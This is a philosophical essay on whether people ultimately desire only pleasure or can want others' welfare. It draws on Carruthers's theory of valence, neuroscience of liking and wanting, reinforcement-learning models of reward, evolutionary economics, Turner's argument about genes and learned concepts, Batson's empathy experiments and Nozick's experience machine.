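This new hedonism starts from the need of people and other animals to compare things that often seem to have nothing in common, such as the taste of honey and the stings they will get taking it from the hive. They imagine each option, feel some degree of pleasure or displeasure at it, and usually choose the one with the best overall balance. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reports that cognitive scientists increasingly accept this account, at least for intuitive decisions. "Valence" is their term for the pleasant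 or unpleasant aspect of a mental state.

At the lake, the parent would imagine staying on the bank, find the thought unbearable, and go to help. This parent doesn't need a separate belief that helping brings relief, because the feeling attaches directly to the imagined option. So Sober and Wilson's argument that a hedonist could lose that belief doesn't apply, and the parent doesn't need Stich's sub-doxastic link either.

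Whether such a parent is a hedonist depends on what pleasure is. Many philosophers have thought it is a feeling that is good in itself. If so, Carruthers thinks, hedonism follows, because people would be choosing options for the feelings attached to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, the main objection to the view that pleasure is a feeling is that the pleasures of music, conversation and sex don't seem to share any one feeling. Defenders reply that these experiences differ in other ways but are all pleasant.

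The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward propose instead that pleasure is a kind of command. A pleasant experience includes the instruction "more of me!", and an unpleasant one includes "less of me!" Carruthers points out that this view would also lead to hedonism if pleasure and displeasure are the basis of all decisions, because every decision would then aim at having or avoiding an experience.

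Carruthers himself thinks that pleasure represents things as good, much as vision represents them as red or round. The pleasure of eating a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, so eating more seems worthwhile. Similarly, the pleasure someone anticipates from saving a life represents the rescue as worth doing. They act for the sake of the rescue rather than the pleasure, so altruism is possible even if every decision involves pleasure. Carruthers uses "good" to mean good for inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. He adds that pleasure doesn't represent fitness *as* fitness, so the rescuer isn't thinking about genes.

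Carruthers thinks the command theory is unnecessary, because pleasure already carries information about what is good for the organism, and this is enough to explain its role in learning and decisions. He also thinks the theory makes two false predictions. One is that commands to do something should show up in brain areas close to those that plan movements, but neuroscientists find pleasure and displeasure mostly elsewhere. The other is that people should look away from a gruesome accident, since their horror would be an instruction to have less of the experience, but they can't help looking. Neither result seems conclusive. Curiosity might outweigh the instruction to look away, and the argument about brain areas assumes we know where the brain would represent such an unusual command.

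Barlassina and Hayward object that some moods are unpleasant without being about anything, so they have nothing to represent as bad. Carruthers replies that moods are about the world in general. A depressed person, for example, looks at a blue sky or a bank of azaleas and thinks "Meh!" But Carruthers grants that failing to find things good isn't the same as finding them bad, and depression is surely unpleasant and not just flat.

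Carruthers may concede too much when he allows that hedonism would follow if pleasure were simply a good feeling. A coin toss can settle which restaurant two people go to, but they don't go there for the sake of the coin. Similarly, a feeling could settle the parent's choice without being the purpose of it. The evidence for a common currency shows that feelings help determine which option people choose, but a hedonist also has to show that people choose the options in order to have the feelings.

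In *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), Carruthers goes further and explains desire itself in terms of pleasure. On this theory, to want something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation. Many philosophers prefer to explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience one wants to have or continue. Carruthers objects that finishing a tedious job is pleasant but rarely makes anyone want to go on with it or start another. If his theory is right, the father's desire for his daughter to be safe contains pleasure, but it is still a desire for her to be safe.

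### Wanting without liking

If pleasure were part of every desire, nobody could want something without taking some pleasure in the thought of it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have found that different brain networks produce "liking" (pleasure) and "wanting" (the motivation to get something). *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, describes their experiments on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain.

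Researchers measured liking by lip-smacking, which both rats and human babies do when they enjoy a taste. Stimulating one brain area made animals enjoy their food more by this measure, but they didn't eat more. Suppressing the same area reduced their enjoyment, but they still ate as much as before. Stimulating another area made them eat more vigorously and work harder for food, but didn't change their signs of pleasure.

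Similar things seem to happen in people. In some older experiments, participants could press a button to stimulate areas near the striatum, and they pressed it almost continually. They showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press the button again, although researchers at first thought they had found the brain's "pleasure center."

These results challenge inferential hedonism but don't refute it. The theory is about the pleasure people expect, while the experiments measured the pleasure animals got. An animal might have worked harder for food because it wrongly expected to enjoy it more. Garson thinks a decisive counterexample would be a person who strongly wants something but expects no pleasure from it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease come close, since they compulsively want more of their medication without greatly enjoying it, and may know this. But Berridge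 told Garson that he knew of no well-documented case in which wanting was completely separate from expected pleasure.

*Liking versus Wanting* gives the more ordinary example of someone who is bored with solitaire but keeps starting new games, expecting no enjoyment even from winning. A hedonist can say that the player, like a drug addict, wants relief from an urge. But, as Butler might have noticed, there has to be an urge to play before there is anything to relieve, and that urge looks like a desire for another game. To avoid this objection, the hedonist has to treat the urge as an unpleasant sensation rather than a desire.

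The new hedonism faces a bigger problem, because it makes pleasure and displeasure the basis of every decision. Addicts can make elaborate plans to get a drug while seeing nothing good about taking it, so their behavior isn't just reflex or habit. *Liking versus Wanting* concludes that people acquire goals in two ways. Sometimes they imagine the options and compare how they feel about them, and sometimes the brain's reward systems set a goal directly, without any feeling of pleasure. If that is right, pleasure is the common currency for many decisions but not all, and some states that move people to act don't fit Carruthers's theory of desire.

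Reinforcement hedonism can allow for people who want what they don't enjoy, if they enjoy the thought of it. But addiction may be a counterexample to its claim that only pleasure maintains desires. Berridge hypothesizes that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system oversensitive to the drug, so the craving persists long after the pleasure has diminished. Garson uses this hypothesis to answer the charge that he calls anything that strengthens desires "pleasure," which would make his theory true by definition. The hypothesis does show that evidence could count against the theory, but if it is correct, the theory is false, at least for addicts.

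Some researchers also suspect that dopamine signals cause both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire. Garson agrees that this would undermine his view. The father's evenings with his daughter would still have made him care about her more, but his enjoyment would have been a side effect. Garson doesn't think the evidence about dopamine is decisive. Either way, experience could have given the father an ultimate desire for his daughter's safety.

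### What plays the part of reward in people?

Many researchers who study these mechanisms borrow ideas from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. In reinforcement learning, a number called the reward determines how training changes a program, or "agent." The standard theory also describes the agent's goal as collecting as much reward as possible over time. If people learn in a similar way, something in us should correspond to reward, and pleasure is an obvious candidate.

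Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning* that the question is hard because animals, unlike machines, have no programmer to decide what they will be rewarded for. Juechems and Summerfield similarly point out in *Where does value come from?* that the taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations whose value the animal itself has to work out.

Haas takes no position on how brains do this, but she uses coffee to connect reward to the philosophy of desire. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has "expected value" because it leads to the coffee. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward. One of Schroeder's examples is wanting his father to be happy. Haas's theory adds expected value to cover instrumental desires too.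 On both theories, another person's happiness can be what someone ultimately wants, and pleasure need not be the only reward.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the standard theory requires reward to be both a simple signal that drives learning and what the agent is trying to get, and that no single thing in people is both.

Inborn responses to food, sex and injury could do the first of these jobs. But if such signals were also our goal, science and love would only be means of triggering them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. De Font-Reaulx notes that people see this kind of behavior as a problem, as with compulsive scrolling through bad news, and can resist it when they think about it. Juechems and Summerfield suggest instead that reward comes from progress toward acquired goals, such as getting married. This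 account gives people more believable aims, but if people acquire their goals by learning, that learning must already have had something to aim at.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence. Signals from the retina help us judge how far away a tree is, but our judgment is about the tree. Similarly, he thinks, reward signals help the mind estimate a quantity he calls basic value, which is what we are trying to get. People can also use other information to correct the estimate. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Someone who understands that a button merely produces the signal can discount it, as they would an optical illusion.

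For the father, the pleasure of holding his daughter would be evidence that looking after her is worthwhile, not the thing he wants. However, de Font-Reaulx also holds that every motive aims at basic value, which sounds like hedonism with a different goal. The father could still want his daughter to be safe for her own sake if her safety is an instance of basic value and not a means to it, just as keeping quiet can be a way of being civil. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates people in proportion to its size, so it is hard to tell what would count as an instance.

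People may also have no single reward function, the rule for how much reward each outcome brings. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster, points out that human brains use several systems to learn what is valuable, which may not share a reward function. It adds that we may have no reward function at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada thinks the model is plausible for people, a view he defends at length in a 2025 paper on "valuationism." He argues that an agent can't learn its reward function from experience, because the reward function determines whether learning has succeeded. Any higher process that could change it would need a fixed standard of its own. Yet people come to care about things that no gene could have specified, such as the Detroit Lions football team.

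Sripada's explanation is that people are born with a basis for attachment. A future Lions fan innately enjoys displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends. Through these experiences, he becomes attached to the team, and from then on the team itself is a source of reward.

The same process could fill the gap in the story about the father. Warmth and smiles would attach him to his daughter, and the news that she was safe would then be rewarding even when he was too far away to hold her. Sripada offers only a first sketch of how attachment works, and it doesn't explain why a parent would become attached to the child's welfare and not just to her company. But if something like it is right, natural selection needed to give parents only the right starting points and a way of learning that reliably led from those to a desire for a particular child's welfare.

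## Can evolution specify a desire for offspring welfare?

If Sripada is right about attachment, parents need to inherit only some starting points and a way of learning. Sober and Wilson made the stronger assumption that a direct desire for the child's welfare was available to selection and no more demanding than a hedonist's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that any genetically based trait can evolve if it has the right effect on the genes that influence it. But parents have to learn who their child is and what it means for the child to do well, and it isn't obvious how genes could give them a desire about something they haven't yet learned.

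### When a built-in desire to help pays

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, start from what they call the helper's decision problem, which is to determine when to help another organism. Whether helping pays in evolutionary terms depends on how closely the two are related, whether the recipient is likely to return the favor, whether others punish those who don't help, and much else. No animal could work all this out every time, so Piccinini and Schulz expect selection to have produced shortcuts that are good enough, such as "help offspring in need." They expect different shortcuts in different conditions:

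| How the organism decides to help | When this works best |
|---|---|
| Reflex | one fixed response is good enough |
| Inborn ultimate desire to help | helping pays in every generation, but the right way to help varies |
| Learned ultimate desire to help | whether helping pays varies between generations, but is stable within a lifetime |
| Reasoning from self-interest | the benefit to the helper is easy to work out, as in an exchange of favors |

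Parental care fits the second row, since babies have always needed help, but of too many kinds for reflexes to provide.

The third row applies to animals such as wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats, which depend on others in their group. Some members take food without sharing any, and membership changes over time, so an inborn desire to help everyone in the group would benefit freeloaders. These animals do better if helping reliable partners feels rewarding and the reward strengthens the desire to help them. The learning mechanism evolved because it benefited the learner, but Piccinini and Schulz still count the resulting desire as altruistic because it is for another's welfare. The father who came to love his daughter through pleasant evenings has a desire of this kind.

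They reject egoism as the main way of making these decisions because it requires too much calculation. An egoist often can't know whether a stranger will return a favor, let alone whether helping will benefit them less directly. This is a good argument against an egoist who calculates, but a hedonistic parent doesn't have to calculate like that. The parent at the lake only has to find the child's danger unbearable, or expect to grieve.

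Piccinini and Schulz give the example of a brain that has evolved to form an urge to soothe a baby when it hears crying. A brain could also have evolved to find the crying painful. Babies always need care, which gives us reason to expect some built-in response, but that response could be a feeling or a desire. As Schulz argued, the direct desire still avoids the extra step of reasoning that a hedonist needs, but nobody has shown that this saves much.

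### Why people want food as well as descendants

Economists have asked why people want anything besides descendants if natural selection favors those who leave the most. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that people who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants. They would eat because they knew that eating helped them survive and reproduce. Any extra desire for food would sometimes make them eat when they shouldn't.

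People aren't born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, or how that chance varies with a partner's age and health. Genes can't easily supply such knowledge, but a small mutation can strengthen a sexual urge. Likewise, selection can spread a taste for carrots without anyone knowing about vitamin A.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person decides whether to take an option, such as eating some food. "Success" means surviving long enough to reproduce. The person has an impression of the chance of success if they eat and another of the chance if they don't, but can't tell how far to trust each impression. Success is worth 1 to them, and eating is worth an additional amount *y*, whatever it leads to. They eat if:

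*y* + apparent chance of success if they eat > apparent chance if they don't

Selection favors the value of *y* that leads to the most successes. In one of the paper's examples, the true chance of success without the food is always 1/3, but the person's impression of it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of success with the food varies evenly from 0 to 1, and the person always judges it correctly. Averaging over all the cases gives these results:

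| Value placed on eating itself | When the person eats | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | when eating looks better | 50% |
| 1/3 | when eating looks better, or less than 1/3 worse | 52.5% |
| 1 | always | 50% |
| 0, but the person knows the true chances | when eating really is better | 55.6% |

Without any desire for food itself, the person goes without too often, because they tend to overestimate their chances of managing without it. If the desire is too strong, they eat even when it is dangerous. The best strength is 1/3. At that strength, the person is undecided when their impression of the chance without food exceeds the chance with it by exactly 1/3. Since no impression can be higher than 1, the chance with food in these cases must lie between 0 and 2/3, and it averages 1/3. That equals the true chance without food, so eating and not eating do equally well on average, and a slightly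 stronger or weaker desire wouldn't help.

The desire for food only partly makes up for the person's ignorance. Its strength depends on the mistakes they would otherwise make in borderline cases, not on how valuable food is. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why the urge to blink is so hard to resist. People almost never have good evidence that they should go without blinking, so there is little to gain from letting them decide. Rayo and Robson, in a revised version of *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, similarly reject the common view that people want things in proportion to how much those things contribute to fitness.

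Robson earlier gave another reason for wanting food for its own sake, which Samuelson and Swinkels describe as complementary to theirs. People have to learn which local foods are good for them, but someone who judged foods only by their effect on the number of descendants would have far too few births to learn from.

In the 2012 draft of their paper, Rayo and Robson distinguish two kinds of information. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food, stayed true for long enough that selection could shape people's desires to fit them. Others, such as where the food is today, only the individual knows. The best desires combine both kinds, and depend more on the evolutionary past where it is the better guide. Their example is a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are more dangerous than polar bears overall, because hikers have to cross so many of them, but hikers worry more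 about the bears. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a polar bear but often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave the decision about crossing to their judgment.

These models explain why people might value external states, such as having eaten, and not only fitness. The same reasoning could apply to caring for a child. Parents can't know how much one more night of nursing will affect a child's chance of surviving to have children, and those who underestimate this effect would do better if they also wanted to provide the care for its own sake.

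However, both models assume that people already value reproductive success, and address what else they should value. They don't explain how anyone could come to want surviving children.

### Is "utility" pleasure or desire?

Economists call the values in these models utilities. Kimball and Willis note that "utility" and "happiness" sound synonymous, but economists and psychologists have given them different technical meanings. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a utility is a number that helps determine what a person chooses. Someone for whom eating has a utility of 1/3 might want the food itself or the pleasure of eating it. Either way, they would make the same choices and have the same chance of success, so selection in the model favors neither altruists nor hedonists.

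Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why it is harder to refuse a steak on the table than to stay home from a hunt. They suppose that our ancestors were better at judging whether a particular hunt was too dangerous than whether they could safely skip a meal. A stronger desire for steak would have made them eat when they should, but it would have sent them on hunts they should have avoided. A better design makes people worse off when they leave a steak uneaten in front of them, which gets them to eat it without making them keener to hunt.

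A parent might similarly be worse off if they did nothing while their child was visibly in danger. This penalty is naturally understood as distress, which would suit a hedonist. But it would also give people a reason to avoid the situation, which for a parent could mean looking away. A dieter might likewise avoid a steakhouse even if sure of ordering a salad.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) do mean a feeling, happiness, which they model as a measurement tool for ranking actions. It measures how well a person is doing relative to a benchmark that rises and falls with their circumstances, so their happiness keeps returning to its long-term average. This model need not support hedonism, because a feeling can guide people's choices without being what they want, as in Carruthers's theory.

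Selection may even have separated what people choose from what they enjoy. Psychologists report that people routinely choose things as if they will enjoy them more than they do. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this mismatch could solve an evolutionary design problem. If it is useful for people's enjoyment to adjust to their past experience, anticipating that adjustment could distort their choices about the future. Separating choice from enjoyment reduces this distortion.

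A hedonist could say that parents overestimate the relief they will get from helping, much as in Stich's design. But we would also expect the gap if parents wanted something other than enjoyment. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what parents expect to feel, and whether they would still help if they expected to feel nothing.

### Could genes attach a desire to a learned concept?

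Sober and Wilson thought altruism was available to our ancestors because even a hedonistic parent must be able to think about the child's safety. But a brain can have the concept of a child's safety even if genes have no way to attach a desire to it. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't directly attach desires to most learned concepts.

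Turner, an AI researcher, arrived at this argument by thinking about AI systems. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. They may be confident that it will form a concept of trees during training, but they can't predict which parts of the network will encode the concept or how, so they can't write a program in advance that detects when the AI is thinking about trees. If people learn most of their concepts from experience, genes have the same limitation and can't specify a circuit that activates whenever a person thinks about death or their family, because those thoughts have no predictable location in the brain.

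The senses are different because nerve cells from the eye, for example, are in predictable places. Genes could therefore specify a circuit that detects cute faces and produces a reward. Turner does not object to mechanisms like that.

One possible reply is that a concept such as "person" might always form in roughly the same place relative to the areas that process vision. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind are organized very differently. In their brains, a circuit connected to the concept's usual place would miss it, yet they still care about other people. This is a good objection to one mechanism, but there could be others. Turner recognizes this, and has put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%, then 8%, then 3%. Turner made the last change partly because of an old debate about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz thought pecking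 was innate, but another researcher traced it to movements that chicks make inside the egg.

If Turner is right, hedonism may have an advantage that Sober and Wilson overlooked. Genes can probably specify the circuits behind pleasure and pain, so a desire for pleasure could be easier to build in than a desire for a child's safety. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because hedonists have to solve much the same problem of connecting a feeling with something the parent has learned to recognize. At the frozen lake, the hedonistic parent has to be distressed by the belief that the child is in danger, or has to expect grief if the child drowns. Stich's sub-doxastic link has to connect relief with helping the child.

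Turner's critics have suggested several solutions. One commenter on Turner's post points out that animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had brains like ours. When someone sees a lion, these older systems change the state of the body, and the brain senses the change. The learned concept of a lion therefore becomes connected to the older systems without genes having to locate the concept. The commenter thinks genes could produce love for family in the same way. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this idea, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. Another commenter doubts that signals from the body would help much with love for family, but considers it an easier case anyway, since some relatives are usually close enough to see and hear.

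Another suggestion is "proxy matching," in which a simple inborn detector picks out roughly the right thing during a critical period, and a more sophisticated learned concept gradually replaces it. The standard example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to a large moving object nearby, usually its mother but sometimes a person. Human parents might similarly become attached to a baby that they hold, smell and hear every day. This would also explain why adoptive parents become attached.

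One commenter proposed that genes could also specify a concept through a few rough examples. The brain would attach a desire to whichever learned concept best fit them. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that people in many cultures come to understand death, and that very small children, who don't yet understand it, seem not to fear it. But as the commenter conceded, a fear of death could also grow out of other fears, so this is weak evidence that genes single out the concept.

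*The heritability of human values* (2022) uses behavior genetics, the study of how far genetic differences explain differences between people, to criticize Turner's broader theory of how people acquire values. Turner answers this kind of objection by arguing that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, but it doesn't follow that genes specify any mathematics. They might just affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. That seems right, and parents could likewise differ genetically in how easily they become attached to a baby.

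Turner's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that genes attach a desire directly to the thought of a child's welfare. It doesn't rule out that genes can reliably produce such a desire with the help of learning. The urge to soothe a crying baby could be inborn, since a parent can hear a cry. But a child under the ice makes no sound, and a fever may matter only to a parent who understands what it could lead to. Parents have to extend their concern from a baby's cries and smiles to anything they believe could harm the child. Sober and Wilson's argument requires selection to have favored ways of learning that reliably extend concern like this, but they didn't explain how such learning works.

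### Desires that come from culture

Parents could also learn some of what they want from the people around them. Stich argues in the 2016 paper that even if altruism exists, biological evolution may be only part of the explanation. The best experimental evidence for altruism comes from American college students, whose psychology is often unusual by world standards. These experiments don't rule out that altruism, like a taste for highly spiced food, is common in some cultures and rare in others.

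Stich imagines Emma, who as a child wants to obey her community's moral rules because she believes that God will punish her if she doesn't. She later loses this belief but still wants to obey some of the rules, now for its own sake. Sripada suggests why people might have evolved to acquire desires this way. Rules help people coordinate, and many different sets of rules can work equally well, so people benefit from following whichever rules their neighbors follow. Selection could therefore have produced a mechanism that gives people ultimate desires to follow the local rules. If those rules require people to help each other, people would acquire ultimate desires to help.

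These desires might not be altruistic. In a 2013 talk, Stich suggested that behavior that looks altruistic may come from an ultimate desire to comply with norms. A mother might look after her child because that is what mothers are supposed to do, without ultimately wanting the child to be well. She would be neither an altruist nor a hedonist, because she would ultimately want to comply with the norm, whether or not it made her feel better. Stich's explanation therefore casts more doubt on altruism than on the case against hedonism.

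Culture is a less plausible explanation for parental care than for kindness to strangers. Other mammals care for their young without anything much like human moral rules, although we can't infer from this what motivates them. Stich allows that a desire for one's own children's welfare might be "hardwired," even if culture explains other altruistic desires. If parents everywhere wanted their children to do well for the children's own sake, while concern for strangers varied with local rules, that would be some evidence that the parents' desire depends less on culture. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because every society might also have rules about looking after children.

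## What experiments and thought experiments show about actual motives

Someone who helps only to end their own distress should be just as willing to end it in some other way. Psychologists can test this by offering people relief that doesn't depend on helping and seeing who still helps. No one can run such a test with a parent and a drowning child, so the experiments involve students and strangers. But a student who ultimately wants a stranger to be well would refute hedonism just as a parent who ultimately wants their child to be well would.

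### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson has run the best-known experiments of this kind. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness toward someone in need, and he thinks it produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. The most obvious hedonistic alternative is that empathy is unpleasant and people help in order to stop feeling it.

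In 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine do a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. The students thought they were seeing her on closed-circuit television, but she was an actor on a recording. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student to take her place.

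The researchers let some students leave at once if they refused to take the shocks, but required others who refused to watch Elaine go through eight more trials. They had also shown some students a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests closely matched their own, which tends to increase empathy, and shown others one in which she had very different ones. The table shows how many students in each group of eleven offered to take the shocks.

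| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine very different (low empathy) | 2 (18%) | 7 (64%) |
| Elaine similar (high empathy) | 10 (91%) | 9 (82%) |

The low-empathy students behaved as we would expect if hedonism were true. Most helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, and most left if they could. But nearly all the high-empathy students helped, even when they could have left. The groups were very small, but Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in several further experiments that varied the person in need and the way of making it easy to leave.

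The pattern changed in one later experiment, when researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful." Even students who reported a good deal of empathy now tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is compatible with altruism, since an ultimate desire to help can be weaker than the desire to avoid severe pain. But the result also shows that any ultimate desire to help that these students had was not very strong. Parents presumably care much more about their children than these students cared about Elaine.

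The students who helped may have worried about what others would think of them. In 1986, Batson's group tested this with notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to read her notes objectively, then invited everyone to spend time with her. In one condition, participants believed that nobody who knew about Janet's loneliness would learn of a refusal, and that Janet would never hear that they had been asked. In the other, they believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused.

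Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did, whether or not anyone would find out. Fear of disapproval therefore doesn't explain why empathy makes people more helpful. But someone who refused in secret might still have expected to feel guilty.

### Would leaving have brought relief?

The Elaine experiment tests hedonism only if the students thought they would feel better once they left. High-empathy students may have expected to go on thinking about Elaine, as we would expect of people who care about someone. A man who has just learned that his mother is in great pain won't feel better just by leaving the room.

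In 2009, Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested the hedonist's reply that people help in order to escape distressing memories of someone in need. They told some participants that a training procedure would soon erase their memory of a young woman's troubles, and others that it would strengthen the memory. Participants who felt a lot of empathy were still willing to help when they expected to forget her. This is the most direct test of the hedonist's reply, but it works only if participants believed a rather unlikely story about memory.

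The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had raised a different challenge in 1987. They proposed that empathy makes people sad, and that people help to improve their mood. If so, people whose mood has already improved for some other reason should help less. In one of their experiments, empathic participants who received unexpected money or praise before the request for help were no longer especially helpful. In another, participants took a placebo that they believed would keep their mood from changing for a while. Those who felt empathy helped less when they believed that helping could not improve their mood.

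Batson's group replied in 1989 with an experiment described in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May 2011). The researchers told some participants that they were about to watch a video that causes "strong feelings of happiness and pleasure," and told others that theirs would be depressing. They checked that participants expected these effects. Participants who felt empathy tended to help even when they expected the video to cheer them up anyway. This conflicts with Cialdini's results, though the methods were different. People who have already received money or praise may be distracted from someone else's problem, whereas people who are only expecting a video are still thinking about that problem.

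### Sad about something in particular

Sober and Wilson think Batson's experiments rule out only simple versions of egoism. Sadness is usually about something in particular, so "any old pleasant experience" won't cure it. A student who is sad about Elaine might know that a funny video won't help, and take the shocks because nothing else will make the sadness go away.

Batson answered that this was just another version of the explanation that people help to relieve their own unpleasant feelings, which his experiments on leaving had already disproved. May shows that this reply fails. If the students expected to stay sad after they left, leaving offered no relief, so even an egoist would have had no reason to leave.

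May's own reply is to ask exactly what these students are supposed to want and believe. They might want to be in a normal mood and think helping will work better than the video, but the participants in 1989 had every reason to expect the video to work. Or they might think that only helping can restore their mood, but May finds it implausible that empathy would give people such a strange belief. If hearing a joke made people more likely to choose a comedy on television, we would conclude that the joke had made them want to watch a comedy. We wouldn't suppose that they wanted entertainment of any kind and had come to believe that only comedies were entertaining.

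That leaves the possibility that they want to be relieved of their sadness *by Elaine being helped*. According to May, Sober has described the hypothesis in much this way in correspondence. But this desire can't be satisfied unless Elaine benefits, and May argues that such a desire isn't egoistic.

This argument depends on how to classify desires that are about both oneself and someone else, which Sober and Wilson had set aside. May classifies them by whose benefit the desire itself requires. Suppose Milhouse wants to steal an enjoyable kiss from Lisa and doesn't care whether she likes it. His desire involves Lisa but requires only his own benefit, so it is egoistic. Liz wants, for its own sake, a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy will both enjoy. Her desire requires Tracy to benefit too, so egoism rules out such a desire. The same is true of a student who ultimately wants relief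 through Elaine's rescue, since that desire requires Elaine to benefit.

May is right about that desire, but the egoist has another option. The students might want this particular sadness to end, and believe that it will end only if someone helps Elaine. Her rescue would then be a means to their relief, not part of what they ultimately want. Such a belief can be reasonable, as when a mother whose son is missing thinks that no video could cheer her up. It is harder to believe that students felt this way about a stranger they had watched for a few minutes. If they did, erasing their memory of her should have seemed as good a remedy as helping, which is why the experiment on memory is so useful.

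Cialdini objected more generally that Batson tested egoistic explanations one at a time. Students might have helped Elaine to avoid a painful memory and Janet to avoid guilt, so no single egoistic motive would have to explain every result. The objection is fair, but the more often egoists have to change the motive to fit the experiment, the less plausible their theory becomes. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) treats the idea that people always help others ultimately for their own benefit as a long-standing assumption among psychologists rather than a finding. Without that assumption, the simplest explanation of most of these results is that some students wanted the other person to be better off.

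### Does the evolutionary argument do any better?

Sober and Wilson think it is hard to settle by experiment whether egoism is true, because egoists can attribute helping to internal rewards, such as a warm feeling or freedom from guilt. Researchers can easily show that people sometimes give up money or reputation to help others, but showing that they would give up a good feeling is much harder.

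Brunero thinks this concedes too much, and discusses Broad's example of a physician who goes abroad to treat the sick, knowing that life there will be less pleasant than at home. An egoist might say that the physician wants to help only because wanting to help is rewarding. If this means that the desire happens to cause a good feeling, the physician is like Barry, and the feeling isn't the aim. If it means that the physician also wants, for the sake of the feeling, to have the desire to help, then this second desire is self-directed by definition, since it is about the physician's own mind. Brunero concludes that no question would then be left to settle by experiment.

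The second half of this argument is weak, because whether the physician has this further desire is a factual question. It seems unlikely that most people who help others have it.

Rosas (2002) makes a more damaging criticism in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*. Sober and Wilson defend the reliability argument and reject the experimental evidence, but Rosas says both depend on the same everyday assumptions about how people act on their desires.

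The two arguments seem to need the same premise, that people who want only to feel better will choose whatever seems the best way to feel better. In the evolutionary argument, chocolate ice cream might therefore tempt a hedonistic parent away from a child. In the experiments, a hedonistic student should therefore leave Elaine or settle for the video. Sober and Wilson suppose that only helping can relieve this kind of sadness, so the student could still be a hedonist. But then ice cream wouldn't tempt a parent with the same kind of sadness either, and the parent would look after the child quite reliably.

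Sober and Wilson could still reply, as they could to Harman, that natural selection can act on differences too small for an experiment to detect. That would keep the evolutionary argument consistent, but they would have to accept that the hedonistic parent was only slightly less reliable, since psychologists could observe a large difference in parental care.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have also used thought experiments to separate pleasure from its usual causes. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from a 1974 book, Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to actually write the novel, not just seem to. He thought we also want to be a certain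 kind of person, and that there would be no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well. But it also seems to refute psychological hedonism, since people who wanted only pleasure would want to plug in.

Sober and Wilson answer this argument by dividing the decision into stages. First the person thinks about whether to plug in. If they decide to, they wait for the machine to be turned on, and may be miserable at the thought of leaving their real life behind. Once they are on the machine, they don't remember choosing it and feel wonderful.

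The misery people would feel before the machine is turned on can't explain why they refuse to plug in. Suppose ordinary life gives a person 10 units of pleasure a day and the machine would give 100. Even if the last day before plugging in came to −500 units, the extra pleasure would make up for it within six days. A hedonist who added up all this future pleasure would plug in.

Sober and Wilson therefore look at the first stage, when people are deciding whether to plug in. At that stage, people find the thought of life on the machine painful and the thought of their real life much more pleasant, even though life on the machine would be more pleasant. If people choose whichever option is more pleasant to think about, they will refuse to plug in, so hedonism can explain their refusal.

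This reply abandons the claim that people aim at the most pleasure over time and says instead that they are governed by how thoughts feel at the moment. But people go to the dentist, although the thought of it is unpleasant, because they expect to be better off later. A hedonist can respond that the pleasant thought of healthy teeth outweighs the unpleasant one. But without an independent way to measure how these thoughts feel, the hedonist could say the same about any choice.

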